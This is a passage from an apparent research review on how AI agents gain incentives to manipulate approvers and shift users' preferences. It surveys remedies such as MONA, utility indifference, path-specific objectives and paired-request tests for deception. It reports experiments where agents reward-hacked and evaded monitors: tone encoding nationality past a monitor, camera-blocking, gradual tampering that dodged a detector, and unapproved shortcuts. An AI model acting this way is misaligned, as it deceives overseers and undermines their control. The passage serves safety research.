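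If an agent already has to ask before it acts, decoupling therefore adds only some protection for the stored ratings and against attempts to make the approver more lenient.

### Short-sighted training with far-sighted approval

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, develop the part of the REALab result that owed nothing to decoupling. MONA stands for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. The agent chooses the action that maximises

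rᴵ(s, a) + rᴬ(s, a),

where rᴵ is the immediate reward and rᴬ is an overseer's judgement of how useful the action will be later. Nothing that happens at later steps counts towards the score for this one. The agent can still learn to prepare for the future, but only in ways that the overseer recognises as useful in advance.

Farquhar and colleagues use Everitt and colleagues' path criterion to prove that a MONA agent choosing an action has an instrumental control incentive only on the state the action immediately produces and on the two parts of its current reward, whereas an ordinary agent has one on every later state and reward. For the household assistant, this cuts the path from today's request through the approver's habits to next month's grants, so the assistant no longer gains by sending easy requests until the approver stops reading them, or by making itself so useful that nobody dares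 to refuse it.

The researchers compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three environments, using the same rewards for both. In the first, a language model wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. An evaluator checked that the tests were correct but not that they were thorough. The ordinary model learned to write correct tests that were trivial to pass, so its measured score was high, but its programs did badly on proper tests. The MONA model had a lower measured score but wrote better programs. The setting is somewhat artificial because the researchers had told the model at the outset to program badly, to leave room for improvement.

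The second environment is closer to a request for permission. A model rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected it based only on the rewritten text. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the right answer, and a monitor penalised any mention of it. With ordinary training, the model learned to convey nationality through tone. It described the same finances favourably for a Welsh applicant and sceptically for an English one, and the monitor did not detect this. The model trained with MONA scored about as well as possible without using nationality, and changing the nationality on an application did not affect its decisions.

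In the third, Camera Dropbox, an agent on a small grid is supposed to push one box into a hole, but it can score twice if it first uses a box to block a camera. Ordinary training with a long enough horizon produced an agent that blocked the camera, but MONA did not.

### Where the approval comes from

MONA's protection depends on how the overseer decides what to approve. In the safest version, the overseer approves an action only if it would help them finish the task themselves. In a looser version, which Farquhar and colleagues expect to be the right choice more often, the overseer predicts how useful the action will be if the agent continues the task. The overseer could also consult a prediction market, simulate the rest of the task, or wait for the real outcome. Each of these makes approval depend more on the agent's actual results, and waiting for the outcome turns MONA back into ordinary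 reinforcement learning.

They tested one of the riskier versions on the loan task. A frozen copy of the model decided on each loan after reading the rewritten application, and the result served as the approval for the rewrite. The agent again learned to hide nationality in the tone of its summary, although its training was still myopic. This is one of the clearest demonstrations that a writer will slant a text when its score depends on what a reader decides. The reader was a model, so the experiment is only weak evidence of how easily a person would be misled. But an assistant that earns a reward each time it is granted permission is in much the same position as that agent.

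An overseer who rates every step is expensive, so developers will probably train a model to imitate one. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, tried this in the grid environment. In the original data, agents given ordinary training cheated in 91.5% of episodes, while those trained using MONA with perfect approval never cheated and behaved as intended in 99.9%. With Heath's best learned approval model, the agent never cheated but behaved as intended in only 11.9% of episodes. Heath trained for at most 3,072 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiments, and ran most configurations only once. The result does not show that learned approval is safe because, as Heath points out, an agent that fails at nearly everything has little opportunity to cheat.

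### Whether short-sighted training is worth its cost

Critics argue that myopic training gives up a great deal for an uncertain benefit. If an assistant emails a plumber, an ordinary training process can wait for the reply and then reward or penalise the email. A myopic process needs someone to judge the email when the assistant sends it. This is difficult when the agent's plans are long or unfamiliar, and Farquhar and colleagues agree that an overseer might never have approved the most original move that the program AlphaGo played against the Go champion Lee Sedol. They accept this loss to rule out harmful plans that nobody understands. In 2025 they advised against using MONA on the systems of the time.

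The critics also doubt that myopic training produces short-sighted agents. For any approval function M(s, a), they point out, there is a reward function

R(s, a, s′) = M(s, a) − γ × max M(s′, a′)

under which an ordinary agent with discount factor γ would prefer the same actions. (The maximum is over the actions a′ available in the next situation.) If good approval ratings reflect long-term consequences, an agent may have to think about those consequences to earn them. But the equivalence holds only while the agent cannot influence the ratings. Once it can, the ordinary agent has a reason to steer towards situations where ratings run high, and the myopic agent does not. The REALab agents that threw blocks only when they came across them behaved in just this way.

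The disagreement about manipulating people is harder to settle. The critics argue that an overseer who predicts where an action leads may be won over by the predicted outcome. Suppose the household's approver has to rate a plan to send ten easy grocery requests this week. The approver imagines an assistant that everyone trusts and that gets the shopping done without fuss, and so rates the plan highly. Training then reinforces the strategy of lulling the approver with easy requests, even though no permission granted later counted towards the score.

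Defenders reply that an approver who understood the plan would reject it. They add that a small mistake in rating single actions is less likely to end in disaster than a small mistake in a reward that the agent pursues by any available means. The MONA experiments partly support them. In both language-model environments, the overseer had to judge only something narrow, such as whether a test was correct, and didn't have to forecast a long plan. The experiments therefore show that short-sighted training can prevent multi-step cheating when the overseer has an easy job, but not that it would do so when the overseer has to foresee as much as critics think a capable agent requires.

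Both sides can agree that MONA does not prevent manipulation within a single step. Farquhar and colleagues say that a MONA agent still has an incentive to make a human rater believe an action will turn out well. They suggest that an agent could explain its action before the overseer rates it, but warn that this makes single-step cheating more likely. A request for permission is this kind of explanation. Longer steps give the agent more opportunity to manipulate. If the designers treat a ten-message conversation with the approver as one step, the assistant can use all ten messages to win permission.

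An agent could instead learn to write requests by imitating those of a careful person. Hubinger's *Open Problems in Myopia* describes a short-sighted imitator that would never imitate badly now to make later imitation easier. Its score depends on how closely it matches the person, so approval doesn't raise its score. But any imperfection in the imitation may be unsafe, and an assistant that learned from sales staff would learn their sales tactics.

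### Making a refusal worth as much as a grant

Designers can also leave the approver's answer in the agent's score and make both answers worth the same. Armstrong (2010), in *Utility indifference*, proposed this for an AI that people might need to destroy with explosives. An AI that valued destruction as highly as its own success would have no reason to seize the detonator. For a request, let U(grant) and U(refusal) be the agent's expected utility after each answer. The new utility v equals the old utility u after a grant, and after a refusal it is

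v = u − U(refusal) + U(grant).

If a grant is worth 10 and a refusal is worth 2 before compensation, the compensation raises the value of a refusal to 2 − 2 + 10 = 10. The expected value of a request is then 10p + 10(1 − p) = 10 for any probability p of a grant, so the agent gains nothing by slanting the request to raise p from 0.6 to 0.8. If slanting takes any effort, the agent does better without it. The agent still has a reason to do something useful after a refusal, such as arranging a repair, because the compensation adds the same amount to every option it has left.

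The amount has to be right. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, prove for an agent with a shutdown button that too little compensation gives it a reason to prevent people from pressing the button, and too much gives it a reason to get the button pressed. The same happens with requests:

| Compensation for a refusal | Value of a refusal | Value of a grant | Gain from raising the chance of a grant by 0.2 |
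|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 10 | 1.6 |
| 5 | 7 | 10 | 0.6 |
| 8 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| 12 | 14 | 10 | −0.8 |

In the last row, the assistant gains by getting the approver to refuse, perhaps by proposing something absurd. Soares and colleagues worry that an overcompensated agent might deliberately cause harm to make people shut it down. Fixed compensation also goes out of date. If a grant becomes worth 14 to the assistant, a compensation of 8 leaves a gap of 4, and the assistant again has an incentive to slant.

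Even perfect compensation has a drawback, because the agent stops caring whether the approver says yes for good or bad reasons. If a clear, complete request takes effort worth 0.5, it is worth 9.5 to the assistant, while a blank message is worth 10. The assistant has no reason to either mention or hide the 45-centimetre gap.

Compensation also makes the assistant choose requests by what they would be worth if granted, however unlikely approval is. For example, a luxury kitchen would be worth 30 to the assistant but has a 1% chance of approval. Without compensation, asking for the kitchen is worth 0.01 × 30 + 0.99 × 2 = 2.28, well below the 6.8 for an honest request for the ordinary dishwasher. With compensation, asking for the kitchen is worth 30 and asking for the dishwasher is worth 10, so the assistant asks for the kitchen.

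The loss is greatest for an agent that already wants what the household wants. In the dishwasher example, the machine was worth +10 to the household with probability 0.6 and −10 otherwise. Honestly asking an informed approver was worth 6 to such an agent, while manipulating the approver into saying yes was worth only 2. Armstrong's definition compares cases with the same history up to the answer, so good and bad machines get separate compensation. Refusal of a bad machine now counts as −10, the value the machine would have had if the request had been granted. Every way of asking is then worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2, so honest asking loses its 4-point advantage. A path-specific objective, which leaves chosen effects out of an agent's score, would have the same drawback if it left out the effect of the request on the grant.

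Indifference therefore suits an agent whose objective the designers distrust, and something other than the agent's own interest has to keep the approver informed. Soares and colleagues object to the simple answer of penalising omissions and deception, because a penalty leaves the original incentive in place and gives the agent a reason to search for influence that the definition of deception doesn't cover. They would rather build an agent that has no reason to search for it. The objection is strongest for an agent able to find such gaps, but experiments with much simpler agents have already shown the same pattern.

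### Changing the request itself

The remaining remedies target the message. There appear to be no published tests of them against an agent trained to win permission, so the case for each rests on the diagram and related experiments.

A fixed format for requests limits how far the assistant can win approval through wording. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) warns that a tired overseer may accept a rationale simply because it is fluent. Training on approval can then reinforce the conditions that weakened the overseer's judgement. A form with fields for the price, dimensions, running costs and main drawback leaves little room for fluent prose. *One Step at a Time* (2026) describes a system that gives a language model a procedure step by step, and each step declares its inputs and outputs as a structured record. The record shows at which step an agent departed from the procedure.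 The system was designed to make behaviour predictable, but a similar record would let a reviewer compare a request with the facts the assistant had looked up.

The format reduces the incentive to slant but doesn't remove it. If it cuts the effect of slanting from 0.2 to 0.05, the gain from slanting falls from 1.6 to 0.4, and the assistant still has a reason to put the mildest drawback in the drawback field. The designers also have to foresee which facts matter. If the form had no field for the width of the gap in the kitchen, it would make an honest assistant less informative.

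The assistant could choose the dishwasher while a separate program describes it to the approver, using the manufacturer's data and the household's measurements. The assistant's wording would then no longer affect the approver's belief, so the assistant would have no incentive to slant it. This works only if the second program is not rewarded for approvals and takes no text from the assistant. The second condition matters because the agent in the loan experiment could not change the frozen reader model, but learned to steer its decisions through the summary it supplied. An assistant could steer a Program that works from its notes in the same way.

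Even then, the assistant can influence the household's decision. It chooses which dishwasher to propose, and it gains by choosing one that looks good in a description, such as a machine with an impressive energy rating and a noisy pump that the manufacturer doesn't mention. It may also choose when to ask, unless the designers fix the timing too. And the household loses any information that the assistant had but the writer couldn't access.

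A second reviewer, either a person or a model, makes the path harder to use but does not remove it. Suppose the reviewer catches a share q of slanted requests and turns each of them into a refusal. A slanted request is then worth 8.4 − 6.4q on average, against 6.8 for an honest one, so slanting stops paying off once the reviewer catches more than a quarter of slanted requests. That rate may be hard to sustain, because q describes only the slants that the assistant uses now, and training can lead it to others that the reviewer misses.

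Uesato and colleagues' experiment with a tampering detector shows how far q can fall. They trained a neural network to recognise tampering, and it caught every episode in which an agent that had never trained against it tampered. They then penalised a new agent whenever the detector flagged possible tampering, and ended the episode if the detector strongly indicated it. The new agent learned to move each block a little at a time. It tampered in 84% of episodes, slightly more than the ordinary agent without a detector, and in 46% of episodes it tampered without causing the episode to be ended.

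Farquhar and colleagues compare training against a weak monitor to using a weak antibiotic, which leaves the resistant bacteria to multiply. Uesato and colleagues suggest using a detector to decide whether to release a system, and not only to penalize it during training. A second reviewer is likewise most informative when the developer never uses its verdicts to train the assistant. A developer who repeatedly retrains the assistant until the reviewer stops objecting is indirectly training on those verdicts.

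Expiring grants reduce what the assistant can gain from one slanted request. In the earlier example, a standing grant for small purchases was worth 40 a year to the assistant, so raising the chance of getting it by 0.2 was worth 8. If the grant lasts three months, it is worth 10, and slanting the request for it is worth 2. But the assistant now makes four such requests a year, so slanting all of them is still worth 8. Expiry helps when each slanted request also carries a penalty. If the risk of discovery takes away 3 per slanted request, slanting leaves the assistant 5 better off with a yearly grant, but 1 worse off with each quarterly one. Expiry also lets the approver check what the assistant bought before renewing. The drawback is that approvers get more requests, which can make them less attentive to all of them.

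Indifference and a separate writer work well together. Under indifference, the assistant has no reason to slant a request or to make it informative, and a separate writer can supply the information without the assistant's cooperation. The designers would still have to deal with the luxury kitchen, for example by letting the assistant propose only products within a price range the household has set. They would also have to recalculate the compensation as the assistant's tasks change, which requires knowing what a grant is worth to it. If the assistant is trained with an explicit reward for each purchase, they can read this value from the training code. If it is a language model whose habits come from several kinds of training, they can set the reward for a refusal, but they have to test whether the model has stopped preferring approval.

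## How to remove the incentive to shift preferences

Designers can rarely stop recommendations from affecting people. Most remedies therefore allow that effect but change how the agent is scored, so that shifting a user's preferences doesn't raise its score.

### Scoring by a frozen model of the user

In *Agent Incentives*, Everitt and colleagues redesign their recommender by training a separate model of the user's preferences and rewarding the recommender for the clicks this model predicts. The recommender still has an instrumental control incentive on predicted clicks, so it looks for posts that suit the user. But its choice of posts can no longer affect its reward by changing the user's opinions.

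In the earlier example, a calm user clicked on 10 of every 100 political posts and 20 of every 100 apolitical ones, while an agitated user clicked on 30 of every 100 political posts. A recommender rewarded for real clicks shows political posts and gets 30 clicks per 100. A recommender rewarded for the clicks predicted by a frozen model of the calm user shows apolitical posts, because the model predicts 20 clicks per 100 for those and only 10 for political ones. The company gets 10 fewer clicks per 100 posts, but its users stay calm.

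The model must predict what the original user, uninfluenced by earlier posts, would click on. Everitt and colleagues suggest training it to predict how many clicks each post would get if the user saw only that post. Even careful measurement of preferences can change them. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that people's preferences shift as they label many examples in a row, although the training treats the labels as independent. Similarly, a long questionnaire about coffee could change a household's answers before the assistant suggests anything.

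Kasirzadeh and Evans object that a frozen model becomes outdated. Suppose a user becomes interested in politics without the recommender's influence and clicks on every political article that appears. The frozen model still predicts few clicks on political articles, so the recommender keeps showing few of them. Similarly, a household assistant with a frozen model would keep ordering sausages for someone who had become vegetarian.

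Designers could update the model every month, but this creates a new path. This month's suggestions affect the household's tastes, which affect its purchases, next month's model and next month's score. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, show how to close it. They imagine an agent that gathers objects in a small grid. The user wants diamonds, but the agent's reward function mistakenly favours rocks until the agent visits the user, who corrects it. The best behaviour depends on how the agent plans:

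- An ordinary agent changes its own reward settings so that rocks and diamonds both count, then gathers both.
- An agent that judges its plans by its current reward function, and foresees that a correction would change its later behaviour, avoids the user and gathers rocks.
- An agent that judges its plans by its current reward function, but plans as if that function would govern all its later actions, has no reason to avoid the user. It accepts the correction and gathers diamonds.

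A grocery assistant built like the agent that accepts correction would choose this month's groceries as if this month's model were permanent, and adopt the new model when it arrived. The proof assumes that the model affects the world only through the agent's actions. An app that showed the household its profile, with a label such as "capsule lovers", could violate that assumption, because people may start to behave as the label describes.

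Updating also doesn't answer Kasirzadeh and Evans's other objection, that natural change is hard to tell from induced change. If months of suggestions happen to give the household a taste for capsules, the next update records that taste just as it would record someone becoming vegetarian. They think designers need a much better understanding of how preferences shift on their own. Until then, a rarely updated model will serve people badly when they change for their own reasons, but updating it more often will also add whatever changes the agent has caused.

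### Path-specific objectives

*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) treats the frozen model as one case of a more general method. The method first divides the world into a robust part, which the agent may use freely, and a delicate part. Delicate states are hard to write a reward for and easy to harm by deliberate influence. A person's political beliefs are a likely example, since there may be no acceptable ranking of beliefs to encode, and designers may not trust themselves to write one. In other cases the law forbids the reward. A trading program's designers may know which share price they would like, but deliberately moving the price could be market manipulation.

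The method leaves the delicate state out of the reward and also stops the agent from using it as a means to reward elsewhere. An ordinary agent picks the action a that maximises

E[U(a, π, Z_a)],

where U is utility, π is the policy the agent expects to follow afterwards, and Z_a is the delicate state as it would develop after action a. An agent with a path-specific objective instead maximises

E[U(a, π, Z_ā)],

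where Z_ā is the delicate state as it would have developed after a default action, ā. The agent gets credit for everything its action does to the robust part of the world, and the calculation treats the delicate part as if the agent had taken the default action. No path leads from the action to Z_ā, so the agent has no instrumental control incentive on the delicate state.

The designers have to estimate Z_ā, and Farquhar and colleagues suggest three ways to do it:

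- With a policy baseline, they choose a policy they trust and simulate how the delicate state would develop under it. For the grocery assistant, this could mean simulating the household's tastes if the assistant had only reordered from a list the household wrote.
- With a state baseline, they skip the policy and write a rule for how the delicate state usually changes, such as a growing taste for iced coffee in summer.
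- With a fixed state, they assume that it stays as it is now, which is what a frozen preference model does.

On one view, the policy baseline is the most principled, but it requires a good simulation of the user. Experiments alone can't reveal path-specific effects that take more than one step, so the estimates depend on a simulator or on further assumptions. A bad estimate still removes the incentive as long as it doesn't depend on the agent's action, but it makes the service worse because the agent chooses products based on an inaccurate model of the household.

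In the simplest test, an agent must fetch an ice cream before it melts. The agent could take a short route, but a person is standing on it, beside a river.

| Action | If the person is on the path | If the person is in the river |
|---|---|---|
| Take the long way | Reward 1, and the task ends | Reward 1, and the task ends |
| Take the short way | Nothing happens | Reward 10, and the task ends |
| Push the person | The person falls into the river, reward 0 | Nothing happens |

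An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river and takes the short way, for a total reward of 10. With a path-specific objective that fixes the person's position as "on the path", pushing gains nothing, because the agent's reward is calculated as if the person still blocked the short way. The agent therefore takes the long way, for a reward of 1. A designer could get the same behaviour here by subtracting 11 for pushing. That works only because everyone agrees that pushing is bad and can say how bad, whereas nobody can write down a similar penalty for each change in a person's politics.

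The agent still responds to changes it didn't seek. If the person falls into the river by accident, the agent takes the short way and collects 10. Farquhar and colleagues say that designers often want this, and for groceries they usually do. If a household starts drinking strong coffee because a friend has an espresso machine, the assistant should buy strong coffee. But an agent with this objective will also exploit changes that it caused by accident. In one version of the test, the agent took a random action 10% of the time, which sometimes knocked the person into the river, and the agent then deliberately walked past.

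### Less drift, but not none

Farquhar and colleagues also tried the method in Krueger and colleagues' news simulation, where population-based training regularly replaced the weakest recommenders with copies of the strongest. They treated users' preferences as delicate but users' loyalty as robust, because they considered it acceptable for a service to try to keep its users by serving them well. For this selection, they scored each recommender by the clicks it would have earned if users had kept their original preferences, or had developed the preferences implied by one of the other two baselines.

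All three baselines slowed the drift in users' preferences by similar amounts, with the policy baseline slightly ahead. The recommenders predicted clicks about as accurately as before, users' loyalty changed as much as before, and training took less than 15% longer. Krueger and colleagues' remedy, which moves recommenders between groups of users, looked better at first but ended with more drift because it made the recommenders more accurate, and in this simulation accurate recommendations change users faster.

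Preferences still drifted under every method, and somewhat even under random recommendations. The simulated users always became more interested in whatever they saw, so any recommender would have changed them. Removing the incentive removed only the extra drift that came from selecting recommenders for their effect on users.

The method therefore also requires what Farquhar and colleagues call stability, meaning that side effects on the delicate state are unlikely to do harm. They compare such a state to a puzzle box that opens when pressed in the right places but survives being used as a mallet. They suggest that political beliefs may be fairly stable, because most people already think for themselves under pressure from many directions. The experiment on X's feed casts some doubt on this, since people who switched to the algorithmic feed became more conservative, and nobody has shown that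 this shift served the algorithm's objective. *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (2026) cites evidence that language models measurably shift people's language towards the models' own patterns, and adds that the ability of AI agents to reshape preferences is still poorly understood.

Side effects are most worrying when the content that best suits the original user also changes them. Suppose the calm user in the earlier example clicked on 22 of every 100 political posts instead of 10. The frozen model would then score political posts at 22 and apolitical ones at 20. The recommender would show political posts purely because calm users like them, and everyone would end up agitated. A designer can prove that a state is unstable by finding one harmless-looking policy that damages it, but Farquhar and colleagues know of no way to prove that a state is stable. For the grocery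 assistant, an easy first check is to let it suggest products at random to a few willing households and see whether their tastes change.

### What the user would have wanted

Armstrong and colleagues suggest another way to choose whose preferences count. Their envelope example had two instructions, one naming a reward function already written and the other a reward function still to be written. They add a third, to maximise the reward function that the envelope would have contained in an hour's time if nobody had switched the agent on. The agent can still write its own message and put it in the envelope, but doing so gives it no information about what the envelope would otherwise have contained.

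This construction can make any learning process uninfluenceable. The designers choose a default policy. For each way the world might be, the probability of a reward function R is then

P(R | world) = Σ P(history | default policy, world) × P(R | history),

where the sum runs over everything that could have happened under the default policy. The agent's real actions don't appear in the formula, so they can reveal which world it is in but can't change the reward function that goes with that world.

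Armstrong and colleagues tested this in their grid with the two parents, using a default policy of walking to the mother. When the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor", an ordinary agent walked to the mother to get the answer that would let it score higher, then fetched the money and scored 9.5. The counterfactual agent could already predict her answer, so it went straight to the money and scored 9.9. In another version, each parent was independently equally likely to give either answer. The ordinary agent asked the father because he stood nearer, and it scored 5.2 by its own measure but 2.45 by the mother's answers. The counterfactual agent made the longer walk to the mother and scored 5.0 by her answers.

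The mother's answer was correct in these tests only because the researchers chose asking her as the default policy. A household assistant's designers must also choose a default policy. They could use the preferences the household would have if it had never installed the assistant, or those it would have after a year of random suggestions, and the two may differ.

In their paper on reward tampering, Everitt and colleagues compare the counterfactual approach with direct learning, the method behind cooperative inverse reinforcement learning. Both kinds of agent have reason to influence the user's feedback only to make it more informative. That is mostly welcome, though it could also lead an agent to interrogate people. Direct learning also requires the designers to specify how probable each piece of behaviour is under each possible preference. The agent never observes the true reward, so it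 can't correct a mistake in this specification through experience. A counterfactual agent can learn how people update their instructions, but it may ignore a real correction that the user would not have made under the default policy.

Kasirzadeh and Evans argue that neither approach can be applied to recommenders. Both require that hidden preferences have no direct effect on what the agent observes next, a condition they call uninformativity. A record of clicks violates this condition because what users click depends on their preferences. If the designers removed all data on the user's responses from the record, the condition would hold, but the recommender could no longer learn which recommendations work.

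This objection invalidates the proofs, but not all of the counterfactual idea. Farquhar and colleagues classify counterfactual reward as a path-specific objective with a policy baseline, and their version drops the assumption that the delicate state can't affect the rest of the world. It allows preferences to cause clicks, and removes only the arrows from the agent's actions to the preferences. But it requires designers to predict how a particular person would have changed without the agent, a problem Kasirzadeh and Evans call unsolved. A company could estimate how tastes change on average by leaving some households without an assistant for a year, but it still wouldn't know whether this household would have discovered capsules on its own.

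### Eight definitions of alignment

All these remedies assume someone has decided which of the user's preferences should count, the original ones or those the user would have developed. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* tests that decision by comparing eight objectives. It assumes the designers know every reward function a person could come to have and how the system's actions would change which one the person has, so the failures it finds don't come from poor measurement.

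| Objective | Preferences that score each step | Main failure |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Those the person has at that step | Rewards changing the person if the gain lasts long enough |
| Final reward | Those the person ends up with | Ignores every earlier self |
| Initial reward | Those the person starts with | Can lock them in, or push the person away from them |
| Natural-shift reward | Those the person would have had if the system had done nothing | Gives up on improving people's preferences, and can still cause unwanted influence |
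| Constrained real-time reward | Those the person has at that step, with a ban on altering how they develop | Often permits only inaction |
| Myopic reward | Those the person has now, with no account of later steps | Allows quick influence such as clickbait, and limits what the system can do |
| Privileged reward | One set that the designers consider correct | Someone has to choose it, and the system may still push the person away from it |
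| Pareto-efficient unambiguous desirability | Every set the person could come to have | Often permits only inaction |

A system that maximizes final reward converts Bob to conspiracy theories in one step, whereas one that maximizes real-time reward does so only once the horizon reaches three steps. Showing Bob the theories makes him a believer who scores what he has just seen at 100, while leaving him unchanged earns only 10. Final reward is appealing because people often judge things better in hindsight, but hindsight is less reliable when the system has shaped it. The paper compares final reward to standard RLHF, in which people rate an answer after reading it, so flattery or a confident tone can improve the rating.

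Initial reward is the objective closest to a frozen preference model, and it protects the original Bob completely. But if Bob already believed the theories when the system first learned his preferences, the system would keep showing them to him. If he later stopped believing them by chance, the system would earn the most reward by converting him back. Updating the model might not help, because if the system has kept Bob in that state, he will say he wants to stay in it. The paper also describes a hypothetical therapy chatbot that learns the preferences of Charlie, who endorses some unhealthy patterns of thought. The chatbot encourages those patterns even if Charlie would soon have begun to question them.

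An assistant that serves a person's initial preferences can also turn them into someone who rejects those preferences. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man called Derek wants above all to be a poet, even if it won't make him happy. His assistant can motivate him to become one. If the assistant is scored by his original ambition, it should do so and keep encouraging him permanently. But life as a poet makes Derek hate being a poet, and he would then score each further step at −10. This change doesn't improve the assistant's score and is a side effect of giving Derek what he asked for. A diagram of the frozen objective would show no path through his later preferences, so this is another failure of stability.

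Natural-shift reward scores each step by the preferences the person would have had at that point without the system's influence. If Bob starts as a believer and the system does nothing, he returns to his original preferences at the next step. The objective therefore uses the believer's preferences for the first step and the original Bob's for the rest. The best policy shows him one last conspiracy theory, for a reward of 100, and then leaves him alone, for a reward of 10 per step. The paper places Farquhar and colleagues' method in this group. The objective's weakness is that people don't always change for the better when left alone. If someone were drifting towards a gambling habit, the assistant would serve the preferences of the gambler they would become. The objective doesn't solve Derek's case either, because he would have kept his ambition without the assistant, so every step is scored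 by his ambitious preferences.

The paper's own proposal drops the search for a single correct set of preferences. A policy π is unambiguously desirable if

E[total reward under π, scored by θ] ≥ E[total reward under inaction, scored by θ]

for every state of mind θ that the person could reach. Among the policies that pass, the system picks one that no other passing policy beats, meaning that no alternative is at least as good for every θ and better for some. A reminder to descale the coffee machine would probably pass, since the coffee improves for lovers of beans and of capsules alike. A year of capsule suggestions fails if the household that loves beans would rather have had no assistant.

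The condition permits influence that every version of the person would welcome. It becomes stricter as a system becomes more persuasive, because the system can bring about more states of mind and its influence must be welcome in all of them. This soon rules out almost all influence. Even one conspiracy theory in three steps scores −80 by Bob's original preferences, against 30 for inaction, so the system must leave him alone. Diana's case has the same numbers, so her AI trainer may never nudge her to exercise. If only inaction passes, the paper suggests that designers reconsider whether to build the system at all. Even inaction is hard to define for an assistant that already does the weekly shopping, because a week without groceries is not a neutral baseline.

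The comparison doesn't prove that no better objective exists, and the paper expresses cautious optimism that designers can find acceptable compromises, since people manage to help friends whose preferences change. For a dishwasher purchase, initial preferences are good enough, because the buyer's dislike of noise won't change before the machine arrives. For years of grocery shopping, natural-shift reward fits better, if the designers can estimate the natural shift.

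### Proposals from 2025 and 2026

*Constructive Alignment* (2026) argues that an objective of satisfying expressed preferences can't distinguish a system that respects people's agency from one that gains their agreement by shaping what they want. It points out that if people form their preferences partly by interacting with a system, the system helps produce the signals it is meant to optimise.

A designer could respond by capping how far a person's preferences may move from where they would have gone under a baseline policy. Such a cap would cover side effects as well as deliberate influence, so it would help where stability fails, but it wouldn't remove the incentive. In the worked comparison of the two designs, shifting tastes gained the inferring assistant 30 points over 100 orders. If a cap allowed only 40% of that shift, and the loss from unpopular suggestions shrank in proportion,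 the assistant would still gain 12 points. It would have reason to shift preferences as far as the cap allowed, always in the direction that raised its score. The cap also needs the same estimate of natural change as a path-specific objective, so combining the two requires little extra measurement.

Other proposals judge influence by how it happens. *The Philosophic Turn for AI Agents* (2025) contrasts rhetoric, which aims to win an audience over for a given purpose, with Socratic philosophical inquiry. It calls such inquiry the only general model so far for systematically changing people's views while preserving their autonomy. A Socratic assistant would ask the household what it values in a cup of coffee and let its members work out the answer. This would allow the improvement that natural-shift reward gives up. But if the assistant's score still depended on the answer, it could choose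 questions that led towards capsules, so a Socratic style is safe only when the score doesn't depend on what the household concludes.

*Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of disempowerment in real conversations with language models, uses a rubric to try to separate induced change from legitimate change. The rubric doesn't count a changed value as a distortion if the user reflected on the AI's view, integrated it thoughtfully and feels that the result represents their own values. It also excludes regret or confusion that came from elsewhere, such as therapy, a religious community or other people. A reviewer can apply these criteria to a transcript without knowing what the user would have believed if they hadn't talked to the AI.

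The rubric is convenient, but it relies heavily on how users describe themselves. A converted Bob could sincerely say that his new beliefs represent his values, and the reviewer would have to decide from the transcript whether he had reflected on them or merely absorbed them. Reviewers also use the rubric to check for influence within a single interaction, so they might never mark a conversation in a year of brief, reasonable capsule suggestions.

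## How to test whether a trained agent acts on the incentive

An assistant that would gain from influencing a household may never have learned to do so. A tester can check by changing what the assistant stands to gain, keeping everything else the same, and seeing whether its behaviour changes. The details depend on the design, because a permission-seeking assistant leaves a message to examine with every request, while a shift in someone's tastes caused by a preference-inferring assistant may take months to show.

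### Pairs of requests

For the asking version, the tester runs each purchase twice with the same facts and approver, changing only how much the assistant gains from approval. In one run, the assistant can't finish its task unless the approver agrees to the dishwasher. In the other, it has already booked a repair that would finish the task equally well, so it gains nothing from approval. If the assistant leaves out the 45-centimetre gap more often when it needs approval, the gain is affecting what it writes.

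The tester needs rules for scoring the messages, and *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) provides an example. It examines customer-support agents in cases where the company favours one outcome, such as store credit, and the customer is owed another. A second language model reads each transcript alongside a list of known facts. It records whether the agent promoted the favoured option, disclosed the one the customer was owed, praised the favoured option without stating its limits, or said something false. It is told not to speculate about intent.

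For dishwashers, the list would contain the price, dimensions, noise and running costs. The tester should also count missing advantages, because an assistant that omits the good energy rating as often as the noisy pump is probably just terse. If the assistant chooses when to send its requests, the tester can also compare their timing, for instance by counting how many arrive late at night.

*DecepEval* (2026) uses a similar design on a large scale. It contains 1,532 test cases from 28 professional scenarios, each with a neutral version and a version that gives the model a reason or an opportunity to deceive. Deception was more common in the second version across the nine models tested, even among those that rarely deceived in the neutral one. The added conditions include pressure, opportunity and conflict as well as incentives, so the overall increase doesn't isolate the effect of incentives.

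### How many requests to collect

Suppose 5% of requests are misleading when a yes brings the assistant nothing, and the tester wants to detect a rise to 10%. The usual standard is a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real rise. The number of requests needed in each condition is then

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.05 × 0.95 + 0.10 × 0.90) / (0.10 − 0.05)² ≈ 432,

or 864 in total. The values 1.96 and 0.84 come from the normal distribution and correspond to the 5% and the 80%.

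This formula treats all the requests as independent. Matching requests by purchase across the two conditions can reduce the number needed. If both requests are misleading in 3% of pairs, only the one where the agent gains from a yes is misleading in 7%, and only the other is misleading in 2%, about 281 pairs are enough. Rewording the same few purchases increases the number needed. With ten versions of each purchase and a correlation of 0.1 between versions, the tester needs 1.9 times as many requests as the formula gives, or about 821 per condition.

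Small effects are much harder to find. Detecting a rise in the rate of misleading requests from 5% to 6% takes about 8,100 independent requests per condition, although that increase would matter a great deal in a product with a million users.

### Whether agents respond to usefulness

*Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) tested whether agents take shortcuts because the shortcuts are useful. The researchers gave ten models seven computer tasks, each with an official procedure and a shortcut. In one task, an agent has to keep a cloud service running when its budget falls short. The agent can scale the service down and request an extension, or it can take credits from another team without the finance department's approval. Each task had eight versions, and each model attempted every version three times, for 1,680 runs. The agents took the shortcut in 86 runs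 (5.1%).

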